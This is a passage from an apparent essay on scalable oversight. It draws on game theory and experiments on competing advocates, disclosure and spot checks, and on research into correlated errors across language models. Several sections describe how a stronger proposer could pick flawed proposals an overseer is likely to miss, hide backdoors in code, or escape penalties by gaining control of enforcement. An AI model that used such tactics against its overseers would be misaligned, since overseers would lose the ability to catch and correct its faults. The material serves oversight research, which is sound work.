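If both stay silent, the cautious patients buy nothing and the others split evenly, so each company sells to 25% of patients. If only company 1 publishes, it sells to the 20% for whom its drug works. The remaining 80% learn that it will not work for them, and the half of these who always buy something choose the other drug, so company 2 sells to 40%. If both publish, each sells to 34%. The first figure in each cell is company 1's share:

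| | Company 2 is silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 is silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so neither publishes, although both would do better if both published. A joint venture that owned both drugs would publish both tests, so competition here leaves patients knowing less.

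If each company can also test its rival's drug, then when both have been silent, company 1 can raise its sales from 25% to 40% by publishing the results for drug 2. Company 2 can do the same in return, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. A counter-proposer therefore needs the right and the access to test B. If it can only advertise C while the first proposer advertises B, the verifier may learn less than it would from one party that owned both.

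In general, competition can't produce less information than collusion, regardless of what the parties want, if the situation is what Gentzkow and Kamenica call Blackwell-connected. This means that, whatever the others reveal, each party can bring about on its own any more informative outcome that the parties could produce together. The name refers to David Blackwell's way of ranking evidence by how informative it is.

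To see why, suppose that colluding parties would reveal more than competing ones. Collusion maximises the parties' total payoff, so at least one party must be better off under it. But under the condition, that party could have gained by supplying the missing information alone, so the competing parties were not in equilibrium. Without the condition, the party that wants more information revealed may be unable to provide it. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition then reveals less for some preferences, so its effect is ambiguous in general.

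They also found that if the condition holds and all parties have access to the same tests, neither adding a party nor making the parties' interests more opposed can reduce the information revealed in the least informative equilibrium.

This guarantee is limited because it only compares competition with collusion. The two proposers with the 60-point bonus meet the condition, since each can reveal everything about the subroutines. Competition therefore reveals no less than collusion would, but colluding proposers would say nothing about the shared fault, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that competition exposes it. The condition also doesn't ensure that competition reveals more of what a particular verifier needs. Competing and colluding proposers may reveal different things, and what the colluding proposers reveal may be more relevant to the decision.

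### One persuader against two in the laboratory

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested whether an opponent brings out more information with human players, using 197 students at the University of Arizona. In each round, a computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and one student tried to guess its colour. Ninety-two students played a version with one persuader, who earned money whenever the guess was red. The other 105 played a version with a second persuader, who earned money whenever the guess was blue. Each version ran for seven sessions of 30 paid rounds, with fixed roles and changing partners.

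The persuaders couldn't lie. Each chose a perfect detector, a noisy detector or no signal, and the guesser saw both the choice and any resulting signal. The perfect detector always signalled the true colour. The first persuader's noisy detector signalled red for every red ball and for 20% of the blue ones, while the second persuader's erred towards blue. The second persuader chose after seeing the first one's detector and signal.

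If the ball is red in 30 of 100 rounds, the noisy detector signals red in those 30 and in 14 of the 70 rounds with a blue ball. The ball is therefore red in 30 of the 44 rounds with a red signal, or 68%, so the guesser should say red after that signal. A lone persuader should therefore choose the noisy detector and win 44 rounds, rather than the perfect one and win only 30.

An opponent changes this calculation because it can answer a red signal with its own noisy detector. When the two signals conflict, the ball is blue 70% of the time, so the guesser should say blue. The first persuader now wins only 24 rounds with the noisy detector but still wins 30 with the perfect one. In theory, it should therefore always choose the perfect detector, and the guesser should always learn the colour.

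Wu and Ye measured informativeness as the chance that a perfect reasoner would guess correctly from the signals. It rose from 87.9% with one persuader to 95.6% with two, and the share of participants' guesses that were correct rose from 86% to 93%. A guesser with no signals could get 70% by always saying blue, and full revelation would have allowed 100%. Adding an opponent therefore cut a perfect reasoner's errors by nearly two-thirds, but would still have left about one wrong guess in every 23 rounds.

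The theory was less accurate about why information improved. It predicted that the first persuader would become candid for fear of the second. Lone persuaders chose the noisy detector in 66% of rounds. Facing an opponent lowered this share by 18 percentage points, but the noisy detector remained the first persuader's most common choice, and use of the perfect detector did not increase by a statistically significant amount. About 73% of the gain in informativeness came from the second persuader's own signals.

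The first persuaders had a good reason to stay vague, because the other players made mistakes. When a noisy detector had signalled red, the second persuader gave no signal about 14% of the time, and guessers didn't always respond correctly to conflicting signals. The first persuaders earned as much from the noisy detector as from the perfect one. A verifier should therefore expect to gain more from what an opponent says than from the first proposer's fear of what the opponent might say.

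Wu and Ye's experiment made the guesser's job easier than a verifier's usually is, because the guesser knew all the detectors and their error rates. Nobody had to think of a consideration that was missing from the instructions. An experiment by Sheth, which Wu and Ye describe, is closer to omission because its persuaders could disclose or withhold information. Competition increased disclosure and made receivers better off, but it hardly changed what receivers inferred from silence. Some information was still not revealed, as in Wu and Ye's experiment.

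### When the parties can lie

Milgrom and Roberts's argument assumes that the party with the truth on its side can prove it. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2022) studied two opposed parties who both know the truth but can misreport it. Misreporting has a downside that grows with the size of the lie, such as the effort of faking evidence or the risk to a reputation.

As a simplified example, suppose the verifier should adopt B if its overall benefit, measured in points, is above zero. Winning is worth 100 to each party, and each point of misreporting reduces a party's payoff by 5, so nobody will misreport by more than 20 points. If B's true benefit is 50, the opponent will not claim that it is negative, and neither party has much reason to lie. If the true benefit is 3, the first proposer may report 15 and the opponent −10. The verifier can then tell that the true benefit lies between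 the two reports, but not whether it is above zero.

Vaccari's model shows this pattern. Every equilibrium involves some misreporting. In some equilibria the decision maker still learns enough to choose correctly every time, but Vaccari rejects these because they depend on implausible beliefs about unexpected reports. In the remaining equilibria, the decision maker learns the truth only with some probability, which is higher when the options differ greatly. In sufficiently extreme cases, both parties report the truth.

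One argument for adversarial courts depends on information being fully verifiable. Hyun Song Shin showed that, in that case, hearing two opposed advocates is always better than relying on an impartial investigator. He suspected that the result needed this condition, and Vaccari confirmed that if the parties can misreport, the investigator may be better.

Experiments in which senders can lie have also been less encouraging than Wu and Ye's. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, put participants in groups of three for 30 rounds. Two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision maker guessed whether it was positive or negative. One sender wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". The senders could report any number in the range, but each point of misreporting cost them 25/3 units of the experiment's money.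 In one condition only the first sender reported, and in the other both reported privately.

On average, hearing from both senders did not make the decision makers better informed. Each sender spent about as much on misreporting as a lone sender did, so total spending roughly doubled, but each misled the decision maker less often. The participants' combined earnings fell. The decision makers sometimes trusted too much and sometimes too little, although they did considerably better than the worst equilibria predicted.

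In other experiments that Albertazzi and colleagues review, senders could lie without penalty, and the results were mixed. Some found that a second sender brought out more information, and two found no improvement in decisions. Wu and Ye's persuaders could be vague but could not lie, so the difference from their results is at least consistent with the theory. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the order of play and whether the second sender saw what the first had said.

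The order of the reports may matter a good deal. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares procedures for consulting informed parties who can misreport at a cost, and favours hearing two opposed parties publicly, one after the other. The first report determines how much the second party must do to overturn it. The paper finds that this procedure avoids wasteful misreporting and resists collusion.

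The verifier does not need to be able to check everything. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied parties who speak in turn and can prove only some of their claims. They found that surprisingly little proof is enough for the decision maker to reach the right conclusions, even if all it knows about the speakers' preferences is that they conflict.

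In the subroutine example, the first proposer claims that B handles every pattern of requests, which no finite set of tests could prove. But if the claim is false, an opponent who knows about the fault can disprove it by sending two requests at once. The verifier can therefore accept the claim unless the opponent refutes it, provided that the opponent knows where to look for a fault.

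## What if the two proposers search unequally?

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already held the evidence, but in practice somebody has to read the logs, run the tests and think of sending two requests at once. A party's search power is its chance of finding a relevant consideration with the time and ability it has. One proposer may have less search power than the other because it has less reason to try or is less capable. Two equally capable proposers can also both fail if they overlook the same things.

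### Paying two advocates instead of one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why two opposed advocates may search harder than one neutral investigator asked for both sides of the case.

Suppose one search may find proof that B would save a lot of money, and another may find proof that B would lose a lot of money through crashes. Each search takes effort worth 10 points and succeeds half the time, whatever the other finds. The verifier adopts B if it sees only the first proof and bans B if it sees only the second. If it sees neither or both, it orders a trial.

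The verifier can't observe effort, so it pays according to its decision. Paying for a trial would reward an investigator for doing nothing, so it pays only for an adoption or a ban. An investigator who makes one search has a 50% chance of finding proof and getting paid. Making both searches also gives a 50% chance, because a quarter of the time both fail, and another quarter of the time both succeed and the results cancel out. No reward is therefore large enough to make the second search worthwhile. An investigator who can search one place at a time will stop after finding proof for one side, and will try the second place only if the first yields nothing. An investigator who did find both proofs would gain by hiding one.

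Suppose the verifier hires two advocates and pays one for an adoption and the other for a ban. Neither can win without searching, and each wins 25% of the time if both search. A reward of 40 points therefore repays an advocate's effort, and the verifier pays out 20 points on average, just enough to cover both searches.

The argument depends on the verifier paying for decisions. Xu and Suen (2012) point out in *Investment in Concealable Information* that Dewatripont and Tirole let payments depend on the decision but not on the particular evidence an agent presents. A verifier that could pay for each proof separately could get one investigator to make both searches. Software companies do something like this when they offer bounties for security bugs. The method suits a defeater that is easy to confirm once reported.

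### How one search can discourage another

Often the verifier doesn't set the rewards. A drug company, for example, wants its drug approved whatever the regulator pays. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies parties like this, who decide how much to search and then what to show. As in Dye's model, they can hide evidence but can't fake it, and silence may mean that they found nothing. The paper's main result is that adding a party can leave the verifier worse off, even if the new party has the opposite interest, because each party then has less reason to search.

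For example, suppose B is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the first proposer wants the verifier to be as confident in B as possible. If the proposer searches, it has a 50% chance of getting a test result, which is right 80% of the time. It shows a good result and hides a bad one. In 100 cases, the proposer is silent in 30 where B is sound and 45 where B is faulty, so the verifier's confidence after silence is 30/75, or 40%. A good result raises it to 80%. The proposer has a 25% chance of getting a good result, so searching raises the verifier's confidence by 10 percentage points on average.

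Suppose an opponent now runs an equally good search and shows only bad results. If the first proposer shows a good result, it expects the verifier's confidence to stay at 80% on average, since the opponent may contradict the result or support it by staying silent. But if the first proposer shows nothing when it could have found a good result, the opponent partly corrects the verifier's mistaken suspicion. In such cases, the opponent is silent 84% of the time, which raises the verifier's confidence from 40% to 50%, and shows a bad result 16% of the time, which lowers it to 14%. The average is about 44%, so showing a good result now gains 36 points instead of 40, and the search is worth 8.9 points instead of 10.

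If searching takes effort worth 9.5 points, a lone proposer will search when the verifier expects it to, but two opposed proposers won't both search when the verifier expects them to. When parties can choose how hard to search, each may search a little less. Kartik and colleagues showed that one well-informed party can then be more useful to the verifier than several poorly informed ones.

They stress that this result depends on each party's payoff changing in proportion to the verifier's confidence. A verifier that must accept or reject can create the opposite incentive. Suppose it adopts B whenever its confidence is at least 35%. A lone proposer doesn't need to search, because B will be adopted if it says nothing. With an opponent, a bad result can lower the verifier's confidence to 14%, and B is rejected. The first proposer then has a reason to search, because a good result to set against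 the bad one would bring confidence to 50% and get B adopted.

The designer of a debate between AI systems can reward each debater in proportion to the judge's confidence, as Kartik and colleagues assumed, or reward only the winner. The designer can also raise the stakes to make up for a weaker incentive to search, which a regulator facing two drug companies cannot easily do.

### Finding evidence and showing it

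Xu and Suen found that punishing parties for hiding evidence can backfire when the evidence takes effort to find. Suppose the lone proposer from the earlier example must show every result. Good and bad results are equally likely, and they move the verifier's confidence to 80% and 20% respectively. The average is 50%, the same as without a search, so the proposer has no reason to search. Being able to hide bad results would give it one. In Xu and Suen's model, a heavier penalty for hiding can even lead to more hiding. The sender searches less, so the verifier comes to assume that a silent sender has no evidence, which makes it easier for the sender to hide bad results by staying silent.

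Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied what parties do with evidence they already have, leaving aside how they search for it. If neither showing nor hiding evidence is a burden, each party shows the same results with or without an opponent. Otherwise, the effect of an opponent depends on which is the greater burden.

Suppose the verifier's confidence after silence is 40%, as before, and the first proposer holds a mildly good result that would raise it to 50%. Preparing the evidence takes effort worth 9.5 points. Without an opponent, the proposer gains 10 points by showing the result, so it does. With the opponent from the earlier example, it expects the verifier's confidence after silence to rise towards 50%. Showing the result now gains only 8.9 points, less than the effort required, so the proposer withholds it.

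With the same numbers, an opponent can help the verifier if hiding a bad result is riskier than disclosing it. Suppose the proposer has a result that would lower the verifier's confidence to 30%, and hiding it carries a risk of punishment equivalent to 9.5 points. (In 2015, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.) Alone, the proposer gains 10 points by hiding the result, so it accepts the risk. With an opponent, it expects part of the truth to come out, which reduces the gain from hiding to 8.9 points, so it discloses the result.

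Both cases follow from a theorem in Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. When two people hold different beliefs about a yes-or-no question but agree on how to interpret the evidence, each expects new evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own on average, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still. A party that hides something knows more than the verifier, so it expects an informative opponent to move the verifier's belief towards its own. This makes silence less harmful to a party with good news and less useful to one with bad news.

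When hiding is expensive, an extra party therefore always helps the verifier, through both what it says and what it leads others to say. When showing is expensive, Kartik and colleagues found that an extra party can make the verifier worse off, even if the parties have opposite interests. They say this qualifies the case for adversarial courts, where preparing evidence is a large part of the expense.

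For subroutine B, this suggests making it easy to submit a failing test and risky to withhold one. But Xu and Suen's result limits how severe the penalty for withholding should be if the proposer also has to be persuaded to run the tests.

### Law students who had to buy their facts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisans search harder. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case about a man who had stabbed his friend in a tavern and claimed self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenters, paying more for each new one, and then chose which to pass on to a judge. Half were told to win for a client and believed that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair decision. The experimenters controlled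 what share of the facts favoured each side.

The average number of facts that each attorney bought was:

| Share of facts favouring the attorney's side | Partisan attorneys | Neutral attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Partisans bought more than neutral attorneys by a statistically significant margin only when the facts were against them. Lind and colleagues suggested that a neutral attorney stops once confident about what happened, while a partisan stops once they have enough to win.

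Partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, so their extra searching distorted what the judge saw. When two partisans faced each other and 25% of the facts favoured one side, about 36% of the facts they presented favoured that side. The attorney with the weaker case bought about 27 facts, of which roughly seven were useful. The attorney with the stronger case bought 17, of which about 13 were useful. If each presented only the useful facts, seven out of 20, or 35%, would favour the weaker side, which accounts for most of the shift. Two neutral attorneys presented the facts in almost exactly the proportions in which they found them.

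Lind and colleagues saw some value in this distortion. The losing side's extra search helps to correct the first facts found if they are unrepresentative, but if they are representative, it makes the case look closer to the judge than it is. This matters for a verifier that counts considerations on each side. A verifier that recognises a decisive defeater doesn't need the right proportions. The result is encouraging for that kind of verifier, because when B's speed and test record make it look like the winner, the counter-proposer is the party with the most reason to keep looking.

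The experiment gives less support to the idea that opposition brings out more facts. Pairs of attorneys presented between 18 and 20 distinct facts under every arrangement, with no reliable differences. The students also bought facts from a stock the experimenters had prepared, so a rare and decisive fact was no harder to find than a trivial one. Outside the experiment, finding such a fact may require ability as well as effort.

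### Choosing the flaw that the opponent will miss

Suppose both parties try hard, but the first proposer is much more capable. It has 50 flawed proposals that would all serve its purpose. For each proposal, the opponent has a 90% chance of finding the defeater, independently of the others. On average the opponent misses five defeaters, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If the first proposer can predict these misses, it will choose a proposal whose defeater the opponent will miss and win almost every time.

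The table gives the chance that at least one flawed proposal escapes:

| Opponent's chance of finding each defeater | 1 proposal | 10 proposals | 50 proposals | 500 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Making the opponent ten times less likely to miss a defeater helps little if the proposer can also generate ten times as many flawed proposals. The opponent's success rate on a sample of ordinary proposals is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do against a proposer that picks proposals whose defeaters the opponent is likely to miss.

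The proposer's advantage depends on how well it can predict which defeaters the opponent will miss. If it can't predict this at all, it has to pick at random and escapes 10% of the time, whether it has 50 flawed proposals or 5,000. Imperfect prediction puts its escape rate between 10% and 100%. Suppose it has 50 flawed proposals and its forecasts are right 80% of the time. It correctly marks as safe four of the five proposals that the opponent would miss, and wrongly marks as safe nine of the 45 that the opponent would catch. If it picks at random from those 13, it escapes about 31% of the time.

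If developers train a proposer against a fixed opponent and reward it for winning, the training will favour the kinds of flawed proposal the opponent has missed before, even if nobody makes these forecasts deliberately.

The opponent can become harder to predict by searching at random. Suppose each of the 50 proposals has its flaw in a different part of the program, and the opponent has time to inspect 45 parts. If the opponent always skips the same five, a proposer that can predict which five can escape detection every time. If the opponent chooses 45 at random after seeing the proposal, even a proposer with access to the whole procedure escapes only 10% of the time.

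This works because the opponent is equally likely to inspect every part and can recognise the flaw wherever it looks. Suppose instead that it has a 91% chance of catching each of 49 proposals but only a 41% chance of catching the last, which involves a kind of bug it understands poorly. Its average is still 90%, but the proposer will choose the last one and escape 59% of the time. When the proposer can choose among proposals like this, the verifier should judge an opponent by its weakest area, and may do better with one that has a lower average but no weak area.

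Random search also gives little protection if the proposer can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of escaping detection, 50 attempts give the proposer a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once, the same chance that perfect prediction gave it. The proposer therefore has to face consequences when a flaw is exposed, such as losing the right to make further proposals.

### Oversight as the gap in capability grows

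The figure of 90% was an assumption. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary trying to defeat it, and fitted Elo ratings to the results. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in 11. The researchers then related each model's skill at a game to its general capability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers.

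One game, Backdoor Code, closely resembles the dispute over B. The adversary inserts a hidden fault into a working program. The altered program must pass the original tests, give a wrong output on an input the adversary chooses, and avoid arousing the overseer's suspicion.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the adversary is 400 points more capable in general. They allowed oversight in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. Each estimate assumes the number of stages that makes success most likely, and oversight counts as successful only if every stage succeeds.

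| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot the hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading because a judge that guesses at random scores 50%, while random players almost never win the other games. The debate figure also concerns the gap between the judge and the debaters, so it doesn't measure what happens when one debater is more capable than the other.

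The 10% estimate for Backdoor Code is a forecast made by extending fitted lines. In the games actually played, even the strongest adversaries did not win much more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the working ones from the overseer. The backdoors were also simpler than real ones, which might spread across several files, and many would have been obvious to a person. These experiments don't show whether capable models can hide subtler backdoors, or how often an adversary would succeed if it could choose among many working ones.

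### When both proposers overlook the same thing

Making the two proposers equally capable removes the gap, and the easiest way to do this is to use two copies of one model. But suppose each copy overlooks 10% of faults. If their oversights were independent, both would miss only 1%. If they overlook the same faults, both miss 10%, and the second copy adds nothing. In general, when each misses a share m and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

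m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%. The first proposer doesn't need to be devious or predict anything for such a fault to get through, since neither party knows about it.

Using models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Two models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after controlling for the other measured factors. More accurate models had more similar errors,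 even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. When they compared models of similar ability from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Two good models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the paper's measure counts only the agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. According to a preliminary analysis in the paper, changing the type of neural network might not be enough to prevent this trend. The paper describes making a model less similar to others without reducing its abilities as an open problem.

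The verifier may share the blind spot too, if it is a language model. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that shares an error marks it as correct. A counter-proposer that sees the fault in B may therefore have to convince a verifier inclined to make the same mistake as the first proposer.

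Later results also support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The correlation was no lower after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one of them is wrong. This measure could help a verifier choose an opponent.

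All this evidence is indirect, because it concerns wrong answers and forecasts, not overlooked objections. A model that answers a question wrongly might still find the flaw in its answer when asked to attack it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some reason for hope. Although models that failed a question in its test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. A verifier that hears objections needs only one party to raise the right one, even if that party is in a minority that a vote would overrule.

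The 98.4% probably overstates the models' combined knowledge, since a model can pick the right option by luck. If fifteen models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right about 98.7% of the time. A lucky guess doesn't help a counter-proposer much, because a counter-proposer must identify what is wrong with B.

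## What can a random spot check catch?

A counter-proposer doesn't help if it overlooks the same fault as the first proposer. A spot check doesn't need a second proposer, because the verifier examines a random part of the argument itself.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose the case for subroutine B consists of many sub-claims, a fraction f of them false, and the verifier checks k at random. Each check misses the false claims with probability 1 − f, so k independent checks find at least one with probability

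1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a quarter of the claims are false, ten checks find one about 94% of the time. This is true whether the argument has 2,000 claims or two million, so a verifier can test an argument far too long for it to read. The number of checks it needs depends on how common the false claims are:

| Share of claims that are false | Chance of finding one in 10 checks | In 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
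|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | 11 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

A proposer rarely needs a quarter of its claims to be false, because one false claim in the right place may be enough. If an argument has 200 claims and one is false, a verifier that checks 20 different claims finds it with probability 20/200, or 10%. It would have to check 190 to reach 95%. The proposer can also add 1,800 true claims, which cuts the chance from 10% to 1%. (Debate procedures that sample from a long tree of sub-claims face the same dilution.)

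These figures assume that the verifier recognises every false claim it draws. If a quarter of the claims are false and the verifier recognises only half of the false ones it draws, ten checks find a false claim 74% of the time instead of 94%. The verifier must also make its draw after the proposer has fixed its argument, as with an opponent's random search.

The verifier can do better than a uniform random draw if it knows which claims are more likely to be false. Suppose it believes there is an 80% chance that the false claim is one of 40 about timing and load. Drawing all 20 checks from those 40 raises its chance of finding the false claim from 10% to 40%. But a proposer that learns this will put its falsehood elsewhere, so some of the checks should still go to the other 160 claims.

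### When cheating stops paying

A 10% chance of detection may be enough if the proposer has something to lose. Let p be the chance that the verifier catches a false claim, g the proposer's gain if the claim gets through, and F the penalty if it doesn't. Cheating brings (1 − p)g − pF on average. If honesty would bring nothing, cheating does not pay when

pF ≥ (1 − p)g.

If an omission gains 100 points and has a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 900 points to deter it. At a 94% chance of detection, about 6 points is enough. A verifier with little time can therefore make up for rare checks with heavy penalties, as a train company does when it checks few tickets but imposes large fines.

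Heavy penalties also fall on honest mistakes. If a careful proposer makes two innocent errors in 200 claims, 20 checks find at least one 19% of the time. With a penalty of 900 points, the proposer loses about 170 points on average and may prefer to propose nothing. The verifier could reduce the penalty for errors that look innocent, but then a dishonest proposer would try to make its falsehoods look innocent.

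Deterrence fails if F is zero. A contractor hired for a single job has no future work to lose. Nobody can fine a program that owns nothing, and whether the threat of retraining or shutdown deters an AI system depends on its goals. A penalty may also come too late, for instance if approving B gives the proposer control of the machine that would enforce it. Without a penalty, a 10% chance of detection only lowers the average gain from cheating from 100 points to 90, so a self-interested proposer still cheats.

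### Checking one aspect of two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, asked how well a verifier can do when its only penalty is rejection. In their model, a speaker wants the verifier to accept a request, whether or not it is justified. Whether it is justified depends on two aspects, which only the speaker knows. The verifier hears the speaker's claims, checks at most one aspect, and accepts or rejects the request. The best rule for what to check and when to accept leads to the fewest wrong decisions when the speaker does whatever is most likely to win acceptance.

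One of their examples can be applied to subroutine B. Suppose B has a speed score and a reliability score, each from 1 to 5, with all 25 combinations equally likely. The verifier should adopt B if the scores add up to at least 7, but it has time to measure only one of them. The best rule is to ask the proposer to point to a score of 5, measure that score, and adopt B only if it is 5. This rule gives the wrong answer for five combinations. The verifier rejects (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), which it should accept, and accepts (1, 5) and (5, 1), which it should reject.

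A random check does worse here. The proposer states both scores, and the verifier measures one at random and adopts B if the claim about that score was true. The verifier adopts every good B. But if B's scores are 2 and 4, the proposer can claim 5 and 4, and half the time the verifier will measure the 4 and adopt B. Of the 15 combinations that the verifier should reject, 14 allow a lie of this kind, so the random check makes seven mistakes on average instead of five.

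Randomness helps when one aspect is uninformative by itself. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who argues that two witnesses contradict each other, before a judge with time to investigate only one. If each testimony can take ten forms, the witnesses agree in ten of the 100 combinations. To claim a contradiction in those ten cases, the lawyer must misstate one testimony, and a judge who picks a witness at random catches the misstatement half the time. The judge therefore makes five mistakes on average, whereas any rule without randomness leads to at least nine.

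For two aspects, Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the verifier never needs a random device more complicated than a fair coin. They also proved that it doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because there is an equilibrium in which following the best rule is still in its interest after it hears the proposer's claims.

They found a lower limit on error that applies to every rule. Suppose B is worth adopting only if it is both fast and reliable, the proposer says it is both, and the verifier can measure only one of the two. If the verifier rejects B without measuring, it is wrong when the claim is true. If it measures speed and adopts B when the claim checks out, it will wrongly adopt a B that is fast but unreliable, because the proposer can make the same claim. If it measures reliability instead, it will wrongly adopt a B that is reliable but slow. However the verifier randomizes among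 these options, its chances of error when B is both fast and reliable, only fast, and only reliable add up to at least 1.

If B is equally likely to be fast and reliable, only fast, only reliable, or neither, the verifier must therefore be wrong at least a quarter of the time. It could achieve that error rate by rejecting every proposal without reading it. A single check is more useful when good proposals are common, but the same problem affects any argument that needs all its steps, because a proposer with one bad step can make the same claims as a proposer with none.

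### Learning two scores from one test

A verifier can sometimes learn everything from one check if it doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) describes a firm that wants to know a job candidate's skill at mathematics, x, and at coding, y, but can test only one. The candidate wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible. The firm asks what share of the total comes from mathematics, p = x/(x + y), then gives the mathematics test with probability p and the coding test otherwise.

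Take a candidate with 60 points in mathematics and 20 in coding. An honest report is 75%. If the firm then gives the mathematics test and sees 60, it infers that the total is 60/0.75 = 80. If it gives the coding test and sees 20, it infers 20/0.25 = 80. Now suppose the candidate reports 50%. Half the time the firm sees 60 in mathematics and infers a total of 120, and half the time it sees 20 in coding and infers 40. The average is still 80. In general, a candidate who reports q (strictly between 0 and 1) can expect an estimate of

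q × x/q + (1 − q) × y/(1 − q) = x + y,

so a false report gains nothing. The firm needs no fine and no prior knowledge of how common each skill is.

This fails if the firm hires everyone whose estimated total is at least 100. The candidate with 80 points would then report 50% and get the job half the time. Carroll and Egorov worked out which goals allow the verifier to learn everything. With two skills, the condition is that appearing to have both must be worth no more than the combined value of appearing to have only the first and appearing to have only the second. This general result assumes the verifier can treat anyone it catches lying as having no skill at all.

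The condition holds if the skills are substitutes, so that a second skill adds less once a candidate has the first. It fails if a candidate is only as valuable as their weaker skill. Someone with 100 in coding and 0 in mathematics would then gain a lot by claiming 100 in both, and the firm could prevent this only by always testing mathematics. But it would also have to test coding every time, to stop candidates with the opposite skills from making the same claim. A subroutine that must be both fast and reliable poses the same problem.

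### Letting the proposer name its best points

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies a buyer who can check one attribute of a product before deciding whether to buy it at a fixed price. Each attribute is good or bad, and the seller knows which. The seller always wants a sale, so its claims alone would not influence the buyer. But when the buyer can check an attribute, the seller can influence which one the buyer checks.

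In the equilibria they describe, the seller names its k best attributes without ranking them. The buyer checks one of those at random and buys if it is good. In their numerical example, a product has four attributes, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from none to four, and each good attribute is worth 1 to the buyer. This gives:

| What the seller names | Highest price at which this works | Chance of a sale |
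|---|---|---|
| Its best attribute | 1.67 | 80% |
| Its best two | 2.00 | 70% |
| Its best three | 2.33 | 60% |
| Nothing, so the buyer checks any attribute | 3.00 | 50% |

Each of the first three rows gives a price above which the buyer would rather check an attribute the seller did not name. Such an attribute is less likely to be good, but if it turns out to be good, the buyer learns more about the product.

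Steering the check can help the buyer as well as the seller. At a price of 1.5, when the seller names the best attribute, the chance of a sale rises from 50% to 80% and the buyer's average surplus rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The buyer can always ignore the advice and check at random, so in equilibrium it never does worse than it would with a random check. At the highest price in each row, though, the seller gets all the benefit of the advice. Ball and Gao found similar equilibria when the buyer can check several attributes, and none of them requires the buyer to commit to a rule.

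### Who should choose what to check?

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a version of Glazer and Rubinstein's model on 540 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender received two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told a receiver their numbers, truthfully or not. A hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11 in one version of the game, or at least 9 in another. The sender earned a point, worth 50 pence, whenever the receiver accepted the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

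Some receivers saw neither card. Others chose one card to see, and in a third condition the sender chose which card to show. The table gives the share of decisions that were right, with two benchmarks from theory:

| | Good hand is 11 or more | Good hand is 9 or more |
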